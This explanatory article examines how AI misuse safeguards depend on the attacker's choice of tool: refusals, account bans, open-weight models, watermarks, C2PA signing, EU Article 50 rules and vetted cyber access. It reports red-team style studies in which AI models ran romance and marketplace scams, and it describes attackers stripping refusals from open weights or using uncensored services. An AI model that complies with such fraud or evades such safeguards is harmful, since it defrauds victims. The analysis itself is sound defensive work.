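# AI misuse safeguards that depend on which tools the attacker uses

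## Safeguards built into a tool, and what they assume about the attacker

AI misuse safeguards are measures that stop or slow people who try to use artificial intelligence to do harm. Examples include a chatbot's refusal to write a phishing message, the identity check a company runs before it lets a customer use a powerful model, and the invisible mark some image generators leave in their pictures. Many safeguards are tool-dependent, meaning that they act only on people who use a particular model, service, supplier or piece of infrastructure. The tool that carries the safeguard is the covered tool, and a substitute is any other tool, without the safeguard, that serves the attacker's purpose at least in part. Anyone who relies on a tool-dependent safeguard assumes that the attacker will try to use the covered tool and, once turned away, will find no substitute that is good enough.

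In romance fraud that assumption looks doubtful. If a leading commercial chatbot refuses to court strangers on a dating site and then ask them for money, a fraudster can give the same job to an open model, which its developer has published for anyone to download and run. Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026), in *Cheap Date?*, tested both kinds of model on this task in a synthetic online environment. The leading models' safety features held, and very small models were not capable enough to run the scam alone. Moderately sized open models complied and were capable enough, at a cost more than 90% below that of human labour. According to EconoTimes, in *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026), the researchers gave 19 models ten attempts each, across a mock dating service, social network and webmail. In 21 attempts, all by open models, the model got as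 far as emailing a request for a bank transfer. A successful run cost about $0.20.

The researchers programmed the imaginary victims to comply, so the 21 successes in 190 attempts measure how far the software can carry a scam, not how many real people would pay. The researchers also did not tune their instructions to each model or try to break any safeguards, as a real fraudster probably would. Still, the commercial chatbot's refusal worked as its developer intended and made little difference to this fraudster. A stricter refusal would not have helped his victims, because he had already stopped using that chatbot.

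### Where a safeguard can sit

A refusal is only one possible obstacle for the fraudster. Others come later, before the fraud causes harm, and different organisations control them.

| Where the safeguard sits | What is visible there | What it can stop | Who never meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model (refusals, filters on requests and answers) | One conversation or task at a time | A harmful answer | Users of any other model |
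| The account (identity checks, monitoring, bans) | Who the customer claims to be, and patterns across many conversations | Continued misuse by one customer | Users of other services, and people who run a model themselves |
| The output (watermarks, provenance records) | The finished text, image or recording | Deception later on, where somebody checks | Users of generators that add no mark |
| The cloud or chip | How much computing a customer uses, seldom what for | Large training runs and large deployments | People with their own hardware, or with a job too small to notice |
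| The supplier of a physical input | The order and the buyer | Delivery of a dangerous material | Buyers who find a laxer supplier |
| The target (a bank, a login page, a piece of software) | The attack as it arrives | The attack's success | Attackers who pick another target |

The provider of a commercial chatbot controls the first two rows. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts, lists the points where a provider can monitor and intervene: the hardware, the user's interactions, the model's inputs, outputs and internal computations, and the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. A provider that spots trouble can log it, block or alter the answer, flag the activity or shut the system down. Providers do much of this with classifiers, which are programs that sort text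 into harmful and harmless.

A provider can learn things from an account that a single conversation doesn't reveal. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*, from August 2026, reports that OpenAI banned the accounts of a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, and blocked new registrations. The operation had used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police scams. But a ban only hinders attackers who need the account. Narang, a researcher at the security company Tenable, told SecurityBrief that scammers who run a model outside commercial services avoid the usage policies and lower their risk of losing access.

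A watermark is a faint pattern in a piece of content, and a provenance record is a verifiable account of where the content came from and how people edited it. Both take effect after the content is made, so neither prevents anyone from making it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) credits them with the more modest benefit of making generated content less anonymous in practice by connecting it to its source.

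The safeguards towards the bottom of the table don't depend on the AI model. A company that makes synthetic DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences, and it gets the same result whether a chatbot or a textbook supplied the sequence. Bengio and colleagues count this screening among measures of societal resilience, along with multi-factor authentication (a login that requires a second proof of identity besides the password) and regular searches for software flaws. They also warn that there is little concrete evidence on how well such measures work against AI-enabled attacks, so covering more attackers does not by itself make the safeguards in the lower rows more reliable.

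The safeguards at the two ends of the table trade early detection against coverage. A model provider can catch an attack at the planning stage, but only if the attacker uses its model. In a romance scam, the victim's bank doesn't see the messages, but the transfer passes through its systems whichever model wrote them.

### Hosted and open-weight models

Whether a developer keeps control of the safeguards in the first two rows depends mostly on who holds the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its behaviour (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface (API). Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Many people call such models "open-source", although that term properly requires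 the developer to publish the training code and data as well.

Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access to a model. At the first level, nobody outside the company can interact with the model. The next three levels allow access through a particular app, through an API, and through an API that also lets customers fine-tune the model, meaning train it further for their own needs. At the fifth level, the weights are available for download. The last two levels add the data and code, first with restrictions on use and then without. The important step for safeguards is from the fourth level to the fifth, where the developer loses control of the weights.

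*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes what a developer gives up by releasing a model's weights. The developer can no longer monitor use centrally, because people run copies on machines it cannot see. It can ship filters and classifiers with the weights, but users can run the model without them. Because there are no accounts, the developer cannot ban users or run "know your customer" (KYC) checks, in which a company verifies a customer's identity before granting access.

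A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the ability to repair or withdraw the copies other people hold. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A developer can publish corrected weights, but Bengio and colleagues note that it cannot guarantee that people who have the old ones will switch.

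Safeguards trained into an open-weight model remain in every copy after release, at least until someone alters them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* adds that halting downloads can slow a model's spread but not reverse it. Bengio and colleagues judge that removing a model from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face is a significant barrier to many casual misusers, though motivated ones can still find a copy elsewhere. Licence terms look weaker than either trained safeguards or takedowns. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

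A model can be both hosted and open-weight. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, reached ten models through a commercial service that passes requests on to whichever company runs the model, and several of the ten had open weights. A company that hosts an open-weight model can monitor its customers and ban them, but they can then use the same model through a competitor or run it on their own hardware.

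Attackers can also switch to a hosted service built to have no safeguards. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*, reports that the security company Sophos found one, called Luciferus, on sale by subscription and able to generate malware. Subscribers don't need to know how to install a model, which weakens one common reason for thinking that unskilled attackers will stay with mainstream tools. However, such services may be unreliable, and their customers have to trust criminals with their money.

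### The test for tool dependence

A safeguard is tool-dependent if it would protect less, or not at all, when the same attacker pursued the same aim against the same victim with a different tool. Otherwise it is tool-independent. A commercial chatbot's refusal to help with a romance scam is tool-dependent, because most of the protection vanishes when the scammer switches to a mid-sized open model. A bank's delay on suspicious transfers depends less on the tool, because it applies to the victim's payment whatever software the scammer used.

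A safeguard can depend on one of the attacker's tools but not on another. DNA screening does not depend on which AI model the attacker uses, but it does depend on the supplier, because a buyer can look for a company that does not screen. A claim that a safeguard is "tool-independent" therefore needs to name the tool. A typical attack uses several tools (a model, an account, a payment channel, perhaps a laboratory supplier), and the safeguard has to be checked separately for each one the attacker could replace.

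Tool dependence is easy to confuse with evasion, which means defeating a safeguard while still using the tool it covers. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have made their systems harder to trick, but that attackers still succeed at a high rate. Because an evader is still a customer, the provider may notice the pattern, close the account, repair the weakness and watch for the next attempt. When an attacker switches to a substitute, the provider has no activity to notice.

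A second kind of failure occurs when an attacker uses a stolen or false identity to get past an identity check, for example by submitting another person's documents or buying access from a middleman with a verified account. The attacker is still using the covered tool, so the model's refusals and the provider's monitoring still apply. Better verification might catch this attacker, but it would have no effect on someone who never applied for an account.

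The third failure is that the safeguard does not react to the misuse, so the attacker needs neither to trick it nor to switch tools. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2026) tested popular safety filters on romance-scam dialogues, and the filters detected none of them.

Squire's experiment shows both that some models' safeguards are weak and that protection depends on which model the attacker uses. Squire asked ten models to play the seller in a common marketplace scam, in which the seller offers free furniture, takes a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. The instructions contained no tricks to get round safeguards. Each model held 120 conversations with simulated buyers, played by the same model. xAI's Grok 4.7 refused all 120. The open-weight models DeepSeek and Kimi collected the fee in 104 and 99 conversations, but closed models also collected it,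 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol Pro doing so in 90 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 78. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 seldom refused outright but collected the fee in only 25, mostly because it let the buyer pay on delivery instead.

These figures show a weakness in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own products that further training could presumably reduce. xAI's Grok could hardly have refused more strongly in this test, but its safeguard works only if the fraudster uses Grok, and almost any other model on the list would have been a way around it. How strong a safeguard is and how much it depends on the attacker's choice of tool are separate properties.

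The right response to a real incident depends mostly on whether the harmful act passed through the safeguarded tool. If it did, the cause was evasion, a false identity or a weak safeguard, and the tool's operator can do something about it. If the attacker used a different tool, improving the safeguarded one will not help against that attacker. Someone would have to add a safeguard to the substitute or at a point the attacker cannot avoid.

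### Hard cases

Refusal training inside an open-weight model works only if the attacker uses that model rather than one that does not refuse. The refusals are in the weights, so they go wherever the model goes and need no provider to enforce them. But users can remove them from a model they hold. The first person to do this is evading the safeguard, and once that person publishes the altered copy, everybody who downloads it is using a substitute. Casper and colleagues put the number of open-weight text models that people have tuned specifically to disable safeguards in the thousands. Evading a hosted model's refusals does not usually create a substitute for others to use, since the provider can fix the weakness for all users at once.

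The developer can instead filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. The UK AI Security Institute, working with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found that filtering could be more than ten times as effective at resisting malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training. Casper and colleagues cite successes with biological knowledge, but also a test on gpt-oss in which one version of filtering was ineffective. They add that filtering seems to work better for whole fields of science than for simple tendencies such as toxicity. Even a perfect filter would leave the safeguard tool-dependent, because it has no effect on other models trained on unfiltered data. Filtering therefore addresses evasion, but it would address substitution only if nearly every developer of a capable model did it.

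A social media platform can look for fake videos by examining the videos themselves, without needing a mark from the generator. In principle, this protection works whichever generator the attacker uses, but a detector trained on the output of a few generators may do worse on a new one. Bengio and colleagues say that detection without a watermark or metadata has a limited success rate. The safeguard also depends on the attacker using that platform, since they can post the video on another site or send it privately to a victim's relative.

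Once a system's owner installs a software patch, the flaw it fixes is gone for every attacker, whether they use a hosted model, an open-weight model or no AI at all. Harm that moves to another tool, target or method after a control is introduced is called displacement. A patch prevents displacement to another tool, but attackers can still change targets or methods, since other owners may not have installed the patch and other programs have other flaws.

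What a possession ban covers determines whether it depends on the attacker's tools. A law against possessing a nerve agent applies to the holder regardless of who made the agent or which software helped, so it is independent of the tool. A law against possessing one particular AI model leaves all other models legal, so it fails the test in the same way as that model's own refusals. Both laws may be hard to enforce, which would make them weaker but would not change whether they depend on the tool.

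### Dependence as a matter of degree

Real substitutes are seldom perfect, so a refusal that pushes an attacker from an excellent model to a mediocre one still provides some protection. It is therefore more useful to measure a safeguard's marginal protection, which is how much protection remains after attackers have responded as well as they can, than to apply the yes-or-no test used so far. Marginal protection depends on how many usable substitutes exist.

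Many models that an attacker can obtain are not usable substitutes, because usability depends on the task. Anyone can download a very small model, but in *Cheap Date?* such models could not run a romance scam independently, so they are not usable for a fraudster who needs that. They might still be usable for somebody who only wants one flattering message. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, accordingly defines a substitute as adequate only for a specified capability and time horizon. A model may replace another for finding software vulnerabilities but not for breaking into a network unaided.

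Commey's model can also be used to work out how the number of substitutes affects the delay a safeguard causes. Each kind of actor waits a random time for an adequate substitute, and λ is the rate at which substitutes come within that actor's reach. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of having a substitute by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). When there are several independent routes, such as theft, a rival company's release or access through a middleman, their rates add up. Suppose each route has a rate of 0.5 a year. An attacker with two routes waits one year on average, and closing one doubles the wait to two years. An attacker with ten routes waits about 73 days, and closing one adds about eight days. A safeguard that works equally well on its own tool therefore delays an attacker less when the attacker has more routes.

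In Commey's baseline, a sophisticated adversary has a λ of 0.95, so the average wait for a substitute is just over a year, and the chance of finding one within the first year is 61%. For opportunists, who misuse whatever is easily available, the rate may be close to zero, and a restriction then blocks nearly all of the help the AI model would have given them. Commey chose these rates rather than measuring them. Commey's model also treats access as all or nothing and the routes as independent. The second assumption is doubtful for open-weight models, many of which descend from the same few originals. Even with these simplifications, the model shows that the same safeguard can depend heavily on the attacker's choice of tool when the attacker is a state agency, and hardly at all when the attacker is an opportunist.

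*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), a position paper, argues that access controls stop working once models are widely available, and that restricting individual deployments then does little to prevent misuse across the ecosystem. This seems right for attackers who are willing to look for other models and able to use them, but much less clearly right for people who try one familiar chatbot, meet a refusal and give up.

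Other companies' hosted models are also substitutes. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that safeguards vary greatly between companies and between kinds of risk, so an attacker stopped by one model could look for another that will help. A weakness in one company's product therefore makes its competitors' safeguards more dependent on which tool the attacker uses, even if the competitors have changed nothing.

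Coverage, the share of all uses that pass through tools with the safeguard, can be a misleading measure of protection. A provider might serve nine tenths of all chatbot users but see only a small part of the fraud, because fraudsters have learned which models refuse. Protection depends on the share of harmful uses that pass through those tools, which is much harder to observe than market share.

The availability of other tools also matters when developers decide whether to publish a model's weights. Bengio and colleagues describe an approach that judges a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. If good substitutes are available, the marginal risk is small, and so is the protection gained by withholding the model. Bengio and colleagues also point out that judging each release separately can miss small increases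 that add up to a large one. A developer may be correct that equivalents of its model already exist, but its release then becomes one of the equivalents that the next developer cites, and it slightly weakens the safeguards on every hosted model of similar ability.

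## Watermarks and provenance: what a missing mark tells you

Watermarks and provenance records depend on the attacker's tool as much as refusals do, but unlike refusals, they can also mislead people. Someone who checks a fake, finds no mark and concludes it is genuine may end up worse off than someone who never checked.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and picks the next token at random according to those probabilities. Often several tokens would work equally well, such as "lovely" or "pleasant" after "the weather was". A statistical watermark hides a signal in many such choices.

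In the most familiar watermark design, the provider keeps a secret key. Before the model draws each token, the provider's software combines the key with the preceding token to split the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured tokens. The share of favoured tokens is γ (gamma), often one half. The software raises the scores of the favoured tokens slightly, and the model then draws as usual. The split changes from step to step, so no particular word appears suspiciously often and readers don't notice the watermark.

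The detector needs the key and the text but not the model. It rebuilds the split at each position and counts how many of the T tokens were favoured ones. Call that count g. A human writer hits favoured tokens by luck at about the rate γ, which gives γT of them on average, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1−γ)). The detector's score is the distance between the count and that average, in standard deviations:

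z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

An unmarked passage of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5 should contain about 100 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.07. If the detector counts 130, z = 30 / 7.07, or about 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked passages would score that high by chance.

A watermark is easier to detect in a longer passage. In this passage 65% of the tokens are favoured. At the same rate, z would be 8.5 for 800 tokens, 3.0 for 100 and only 1.9 for 40. A few per cent of human-written passages would score 1.9 or higher. The detector's operator also has to choose the z score at which to flag a passage. With a threshold of 4, a platform that scanned a million human-written passages would wrongly flag about 30, which is tolerable for research but less so for accusing students. The signal is also weaker where the model has little choice of words, as in an address or a quotation.

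This kind of watermarking happens while the model is drawing tokens, so whoever runs the model decides whether to use it. That is the provider for a hosted model and the user for an open-weight model.

### Image watermarks and signed records

An image has more room for a hidden signal than a paragraph of text. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) describes methods for watermarking a finished image. Some change selected pixels directly. Others change the mathematical form that compression software converts an image into, which takes more computing but produces a sturdier mark.

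A developer can also mark an image while the model is making it. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it in steps into a picture. The developer adds a pattern to the starting noise, and a detector later checks the picture for traces of it. Rijsbosch and colleagues expect such marks to be much harder to remove, although they take a lot of computation and only people with access to the detector can check for them.

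Metadata is information stored in an image file alongside the pixels, such as the date or the name of the software. Anyone can rewrite ordinary metadata, so by itself it proves little. The C2PA standard, named after an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, adds a cryptographic signature. The image generator computes a hash, a short string that changes if the image changes. It puts the hash in a record with a statement of how the image was made, and signs the record with a private key. A recipient checks the signature against a list of trusted signers and recomputes the hash. The check fails if anyone has altered the image or the statement since it was signed.

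The signature protects the record against forgery but not against loss. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that social media platforms often strip metadata automatically, to save bandwidth and protect privacy, so a picture can lose its record without anyone intending it. A watermark in the pixels may survive the same upload. A checker can also sometimes recover the lost record using a fingerprint, a code that software computes from the image and compares with a database. Determined users can remove or damage marks of every kind, and an image has no mark to begin with if its generator never added one.

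### Drawing conclusions from a mark or its absence

When a detector with few false alarms finds a mark, the content has almost certainly passed through a tool that adds it. This doesn't show that the content is false or that its maker meant to deceive. A photographer who used an AI tool to tidy a sky may end up with much the same record as a fraudster who invented an entire scene.

A mark may be missing because no AI was involved, because the generator doesn't add marks, or because the mark was lost. It may also be present but undetected because nobody ran the right company's detector. How much weight to give a missing mark depends on what share of fakes are marked to begin with.

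Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 images, of which 200 are malicious fakes, and the other 800 never trigger the detector. If 30% of the fakes carry marks, the detector catches 60. Of the 940 unmarked images, 140 are fake, so a missing mark lowers the chance that an image is fake from 20% to 14.9%. Now suppose the forgers find out which generators add marks and switch to others, until only 5% of the fakes carry one. The detector catches 10, and 190 of the remaining 990 images are fake, so a missing mark lowers the chance only from 20% to 19.2%.

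More generally, let p be the share of fakes among all the images and c the share of fakes on which the detector finds a mark. The share of fakes among the unmarked images is then p(1 − c) / (1 − pc). With p at 20%, it falls slowly at first:

| Fakes with a detectable mark | Fakes left unmarked | Unmarked images in all | Share of unmarked images that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |
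| 5% | 190 | 990 | 19.2% |
| 30% | 140 | 940 | 14.9% |
| 60% | 80 | 880 | 9.1% |
| 90% | 20 | 820 | 2.4% |

To get the last figure down to 1%, the detector would have to find marks on about 96% of malicious fakes. At least that share would have to come from marking tools and still have their marks when someone checks.

The example leaves out the many AI images that people make for harmless reasons. Suppose that 300 of the newsroom's 800 honest images came from AI tools, and that 80% of those carry marks. If 30% of the malicious fakes also carry marks, the detector finds 300 marked images, of which 60, or 20%, are malicious. The share among the unmarked images is also 20%, so a mark gives no information about malice. Once the forgers have switched tools and only 5% of their fakes carry marks, 4% of the marked images are malicious, compared with 25.3% of the unmarked ones. A mark is then weak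 evidence that an image is honest, and an editor who treats marked images as suspect and unmarked ones as safe would be trusting the group more likely to be malicious.

### How many image generators added marks before the law required it

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 widely used image generators before the EU's marking rules took effect. Most came from the top results in Google Search and Apple's App Store, and the rest from the most downloaded and trending entries on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They requested at least two pictures from each system, one of a PhD student and one that was clearly a deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They searched the files for metadata, C2PA records and known watermarks, and read the companies' documentation.

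They found a machine-readable mark in 19 systems (38%) and an automatic visible label in four (8%). Both were unevenly spread:

| Type of system | Tested | Machine-readable mark | Visible label always added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app, such as ChatGPT or Gemini | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| App that uses another company's model through an API | 15 | 6 | 1 |
| Open models and apps on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 0 |
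| App under its own brand, underlying model not disclosed | 15 | 3 | 1 |

Even the 38% figure is generous. Five of the 19 systems marked only some of their images, and none of those five was in the top row. Twelve systems used metadata, the most common mark. Another five used visible labels that users could turn off or avoid, sometimes by paying for a subscription.

Watermarks often failed to pass from a model to the apps that other companies built on it. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, whose open models many of the apps use, publish watermarking software with some of their models. Rijsbosch and colleagues found the watermark from this software in six systems that did not disclose it, but could not find it in many others that used the same companies' models. None of the five popular open models they tried directly on Hugging Face produced a detectable mark.

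The audit may have missed private watermarks that the companies never disclosed. It also counts an obscure phone app and ChatGPT as one system each, so the share of AI images with marks could well have been higher than 38%. But counting systems is the right way to assess protection against forgers, because a forger needs only one suitable generator, and the researchers could find no mark in 31 of these 50 popular ones.

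### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has made marking a legal duty, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain whom it binds. A provider, meaning whoever puts an AI system on the market under its own name, must ensure that the system's output carries a machine-readable mark that others can detect. A deployer, meaning a person or organisation that uses the system for non-private purposes, must disclose deepfakes. The deployer must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

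Fraudsters are unlikely to label their own deepfakes, even if the law requires it. The provider's duty is more useful against them because it doesn't depend on their cooperation, but it only works if they use that provider's system. Platforms that only distribute other people's content have neither duty, though the Commission encourages them to preserve marks.

Article 50 applies to AI systems, not to models alone. A model becomes a system when someone adds the parts that make it usable, such as an interface. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the final Guidelines say the Article covers complete open-source systems but not components, including models, that are not systems by themselves. A company that builds a picture app on open weights must therefore mark the pictures, but the developer that published the weights need not have built in a mark. If a forger downloads those weights and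 runs them at home, no company has a duty to mark the output.

Drafters of the accompanying Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026, tried to narrow this gap. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the first draft would have imposed firm obligations on model developers who signed it. The final version only encourages them to build in marking. Rijsbosch and colleagues had called for marking at the model stage, arguing that only a few developers make advanced image models and that app makers would then have to remove a mark rather than add one. This would probably put marks on more of the output from careless users of open models, but it could not affect the unmarked weights that people have already downloaded.

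The Code is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with Article 50. Its main technical requirement is two layers of marking, normally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single technique meets the Act's standards. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, concludes that C2PA is the only technology that satisfies the metadata requirement, although the Code doesn't name it. One layer is enough for plain text, which cannot carry metadata, and for AI inside closed physical products.

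Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) adds that signatories need not watermark text of under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Some such threshold is hard to avoid, because short texts tend to produce z-scores too low for reliable detection. It also leaves out a good deal of fraud, since a text message from a false bank or an opening line on a dating site is usually much shorter. Article 50(2) doesn't cover source code either, so the marking duty doesn't apply to malware.

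Signatories must also offer a way to detect their marks, free of charge in most cases. At present, someone who wants to rule out the main generators has to try each company's detector in turn. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors interoperable, for instance through a shared service or a readable signpost in the content that shows which detector to use. A negative result would then rule out many tools at once, but not generators that don't mark their output. The Code leaves detection of unmarked AI content optional because the available methods are not yet reliable enough.

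The marking duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Fines run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Repeating the 2025 audit after 2 December would show how much difference the law has made.

The list of signatories gives some idea of which companies intend to follow the Code. By the end of July, the European Commission counted about 190 organisations that had signed, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Black Forest Labs. Its continually updated list has shown 95 signatories to the section for providers, with xAI, Midjourney and Stability AI not among them. Companies that don't sign must still obey Article 50 and convince the authorities by other means that they do.

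Enforcement may be hardest against the small apps where Rijsbosch and colleagues found the fewest marks. Only three of the 40 systems they drew from search results and the App Store had a provider in an EU country. The Act also binds foreign providers whose output is used in the EU, but the Guidelines add that incidental or unauthorised use there should not by itself make the Act apply to a provider that never offered its system in the EU. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) adds that there are no common benchmarks for marking yet, so providers will at first rely largely on their own tests.

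### Claude's text watermark

Anthropic, a signatory, now puts an invisible watermark in the text its Claude models generate, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. The company lists 19 models that support the watermark, including many released before August 2026. The watermark applies worldwide, in Anthropic's own products and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When Claude creates a supported type of file, such as a PNG image, the file also gets a signed C2PA record.

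Anthropic applies the watermark at the model level, so a company that builds a product on Claude cannot accidentally leave it out, the way many of the image apps seem to have done. Anthropic can do this because it or its partners host Claude.

Anthropic acknowledges several limits. A detected mark indicates that Claude may have processed the text, but the author may only have asked for a translation or a proofread. A missing mark does not show that no AI was used. The passage may be too short or heavily edited, or it may come from a Claude model that did not yet support marking. On six of the older models, some settings also make the watermark unreliable. The limit that matters most for fraud is that Anthropic's detector identifies only Claude's marks, so it does not flag text from another company's model.

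For now, the people most likely to receive a deceptive message cannot use the text detector. Anyone can use the company's checker for files, but the text detector is in a private preview for regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, similar groups and some business customers. Anthropic gives no rates of false alarms or misses, so an outsider who receives a result cannot do the kind of calculation the newsroom did above.

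### Signing authentic content instead

The opposite approach is to mark genuine content. A camera or phone signs each picture as it takes it, using a private key held in protected hardware. Editing software that supports the C2PA standard adds a signed entry for every change, so a reader can trace the published picture back to the device. The same standard is also used to mark AI output.

The usefulness of camera signatures depends on the tools honest people use rather than the forger's. A forger gains nothing by switching generators, because none of them will give a fake the signature of a trusted camera. To get one, the forger would have to defeat the signing system, which is evasion. In the newsroom's pile, suppose that 10% of the 800 honest images carry a camera's signature and that none of the fakes do. The 80 signed images are then safe to treat as genuine, but 200 of the remaining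 920 are fake, or 21.7%, barely more than the 20% in the whole pile. If 95% of the honest images carried signatures, a missing signature would be a real warning, because only 40 honest images would lack one and 83% of the unsigned images would be fake.

Signing is far from universal among the world's photographs, and many honest pictures may never be signed. People keep old phones for years, platforms strip provenance records, and a witness to a crime may have good reason not to attach a traceable signature to a video. A public rule of distrusting unsigned pictures would harm such people most. A signature shows which device recorded a scene and when, but it doesn't verify the caption, and the scene may be staged or years old.

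Signing looks much more practical where the recipient can insist on it. An insurer can require customers to photograph damage through its own app, and a news agency can issue signing cameras to its staff. Nearly every genuine picture in that channel then carries a signature, so one without it should be checked more closely.

### Why mark AI content if attackers can switch

Most people who make pictures or text with AI have no reason to hide it and will not change tools to avoid an invisible mark. Marking their output also helps against one kind of deception in which nobody switches tools. For example, someone makes a picture of a flooded city as a joke, and a stranger later reposts it as news. The picture has a fair chance of carrying a watermark, because the person who generated it was not trying to avoid one.

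Some criminals use covered tools too, as the Cambodian scam operation that relied on ChatGPT did. A mark on their output could help an investigator trace messages or pictures to a provider that holds account records. It is uncertain how many criminals will keep using such tools once marking is widely known.

Platforms can read marks automatically and label posts without relying on the person who posts them. Several of the companies that already marked their images in the 2025 audit, including Google, X and Microsoft, also run a large platform or search engine, so they have their own reasons to want AI content identifiable. "Made with AI" is a fair label for a post with a valid mark, except in some cases of light editing. Labelling all other posts "no AI detected" would invite the mistake described in the newsroom example, and a platform would do better to leave them unlabelled.

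Researchers can use marks to study how AI content spreads, and the Code guarantees independent researchers free use of the signatories' detectors. If 400 posts in a sample of 10,000 carry marks, then apart from occasional false positives, at least 4% of the sample has passed through an AI tool. Changes over time are harder to interpret, because a fall to 300 the following year could mean that people were posting less AI content or that they had moved to generators that don't add marks. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need regular audits of which tools add marks and estimates of how much people use each one.

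Honest users can also switch tools if marking has drawbacks for them. Rijsbosch and colleagues warn that visible labels on every image could draw customers to providers that ignore the rules, which would reduce coverage even among people with nothing to hide. Invisible marks give users less reason to leave, unless they make the product worse. In the summer of 2026, some critics claimed that text watermarks degrade AI writing, but Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that experts rejected this claim.

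## Identity checks and vetted access to hosted models

An identity check happens earlier than watermarking and applies to the customer instead of the content, so a provider can offer the same model to different people on different terms. AI companies have copied much of the procedure from banks, which have long run know-your-customer (KYC) checks on new clients and monitored their accounts afterwards.

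### What a provider asks for

Anthropic asks only some customers to verify their identity, for instance those who want certain capabilities. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, these customers need a phone with a camera and a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may also have to take a live selfie. Scans, screenshots and digital IDs aren't accepted, presumably because files are easier to alter. An outside company, Persona Identities, runs the check and stores the images, which Anthropic can consult if, say, a customer appeals.

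OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* lists further requirements for organisations, which must provide their legal name and address and, on request, a tax or registration number, official documents and proof that the applicant may act for the organisation. OpenAI may compare these details with business and tax records. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder to run many accounts with one passport or to return after a ban with a new email address.

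A provider can learn who somebody is from a genuine passport but very little about what they intend, so companies add other controls. They ask about the applicant's work and sort customers into tiers, with fewer refusals for those they have vetted more thoroughly. They also keep records. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* sets a default of 30 days' data retention for safety monitoring on the company's most capable cybersecurity and biology models. Customers who break the rules can lose their accounts.

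### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

Tiered access is most developed in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders often make the same request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer about to fix the flaws or from someone planning to exploit them. OpenAI can't tell which from the request alone, so it considers who is asking. It launched the programme as a pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex.

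In April, OpenAI set out to extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model trained to refuse less, for customers in the highest tiers. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them.

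The programme has had two main tiers since August. Daybreak Blue removes the external filters from a general model, GPT-5.6 Sol at the time, but leaves the refusals that OpenAI trained into it. Daybreak Red adds models built for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the tiers on an internal set of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of these for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only in Red, complied with 95.0%. Nearly all the extra help with these requests therefore requires Red approval. The test measures only how often the models comply, so the exploits they write may not work.

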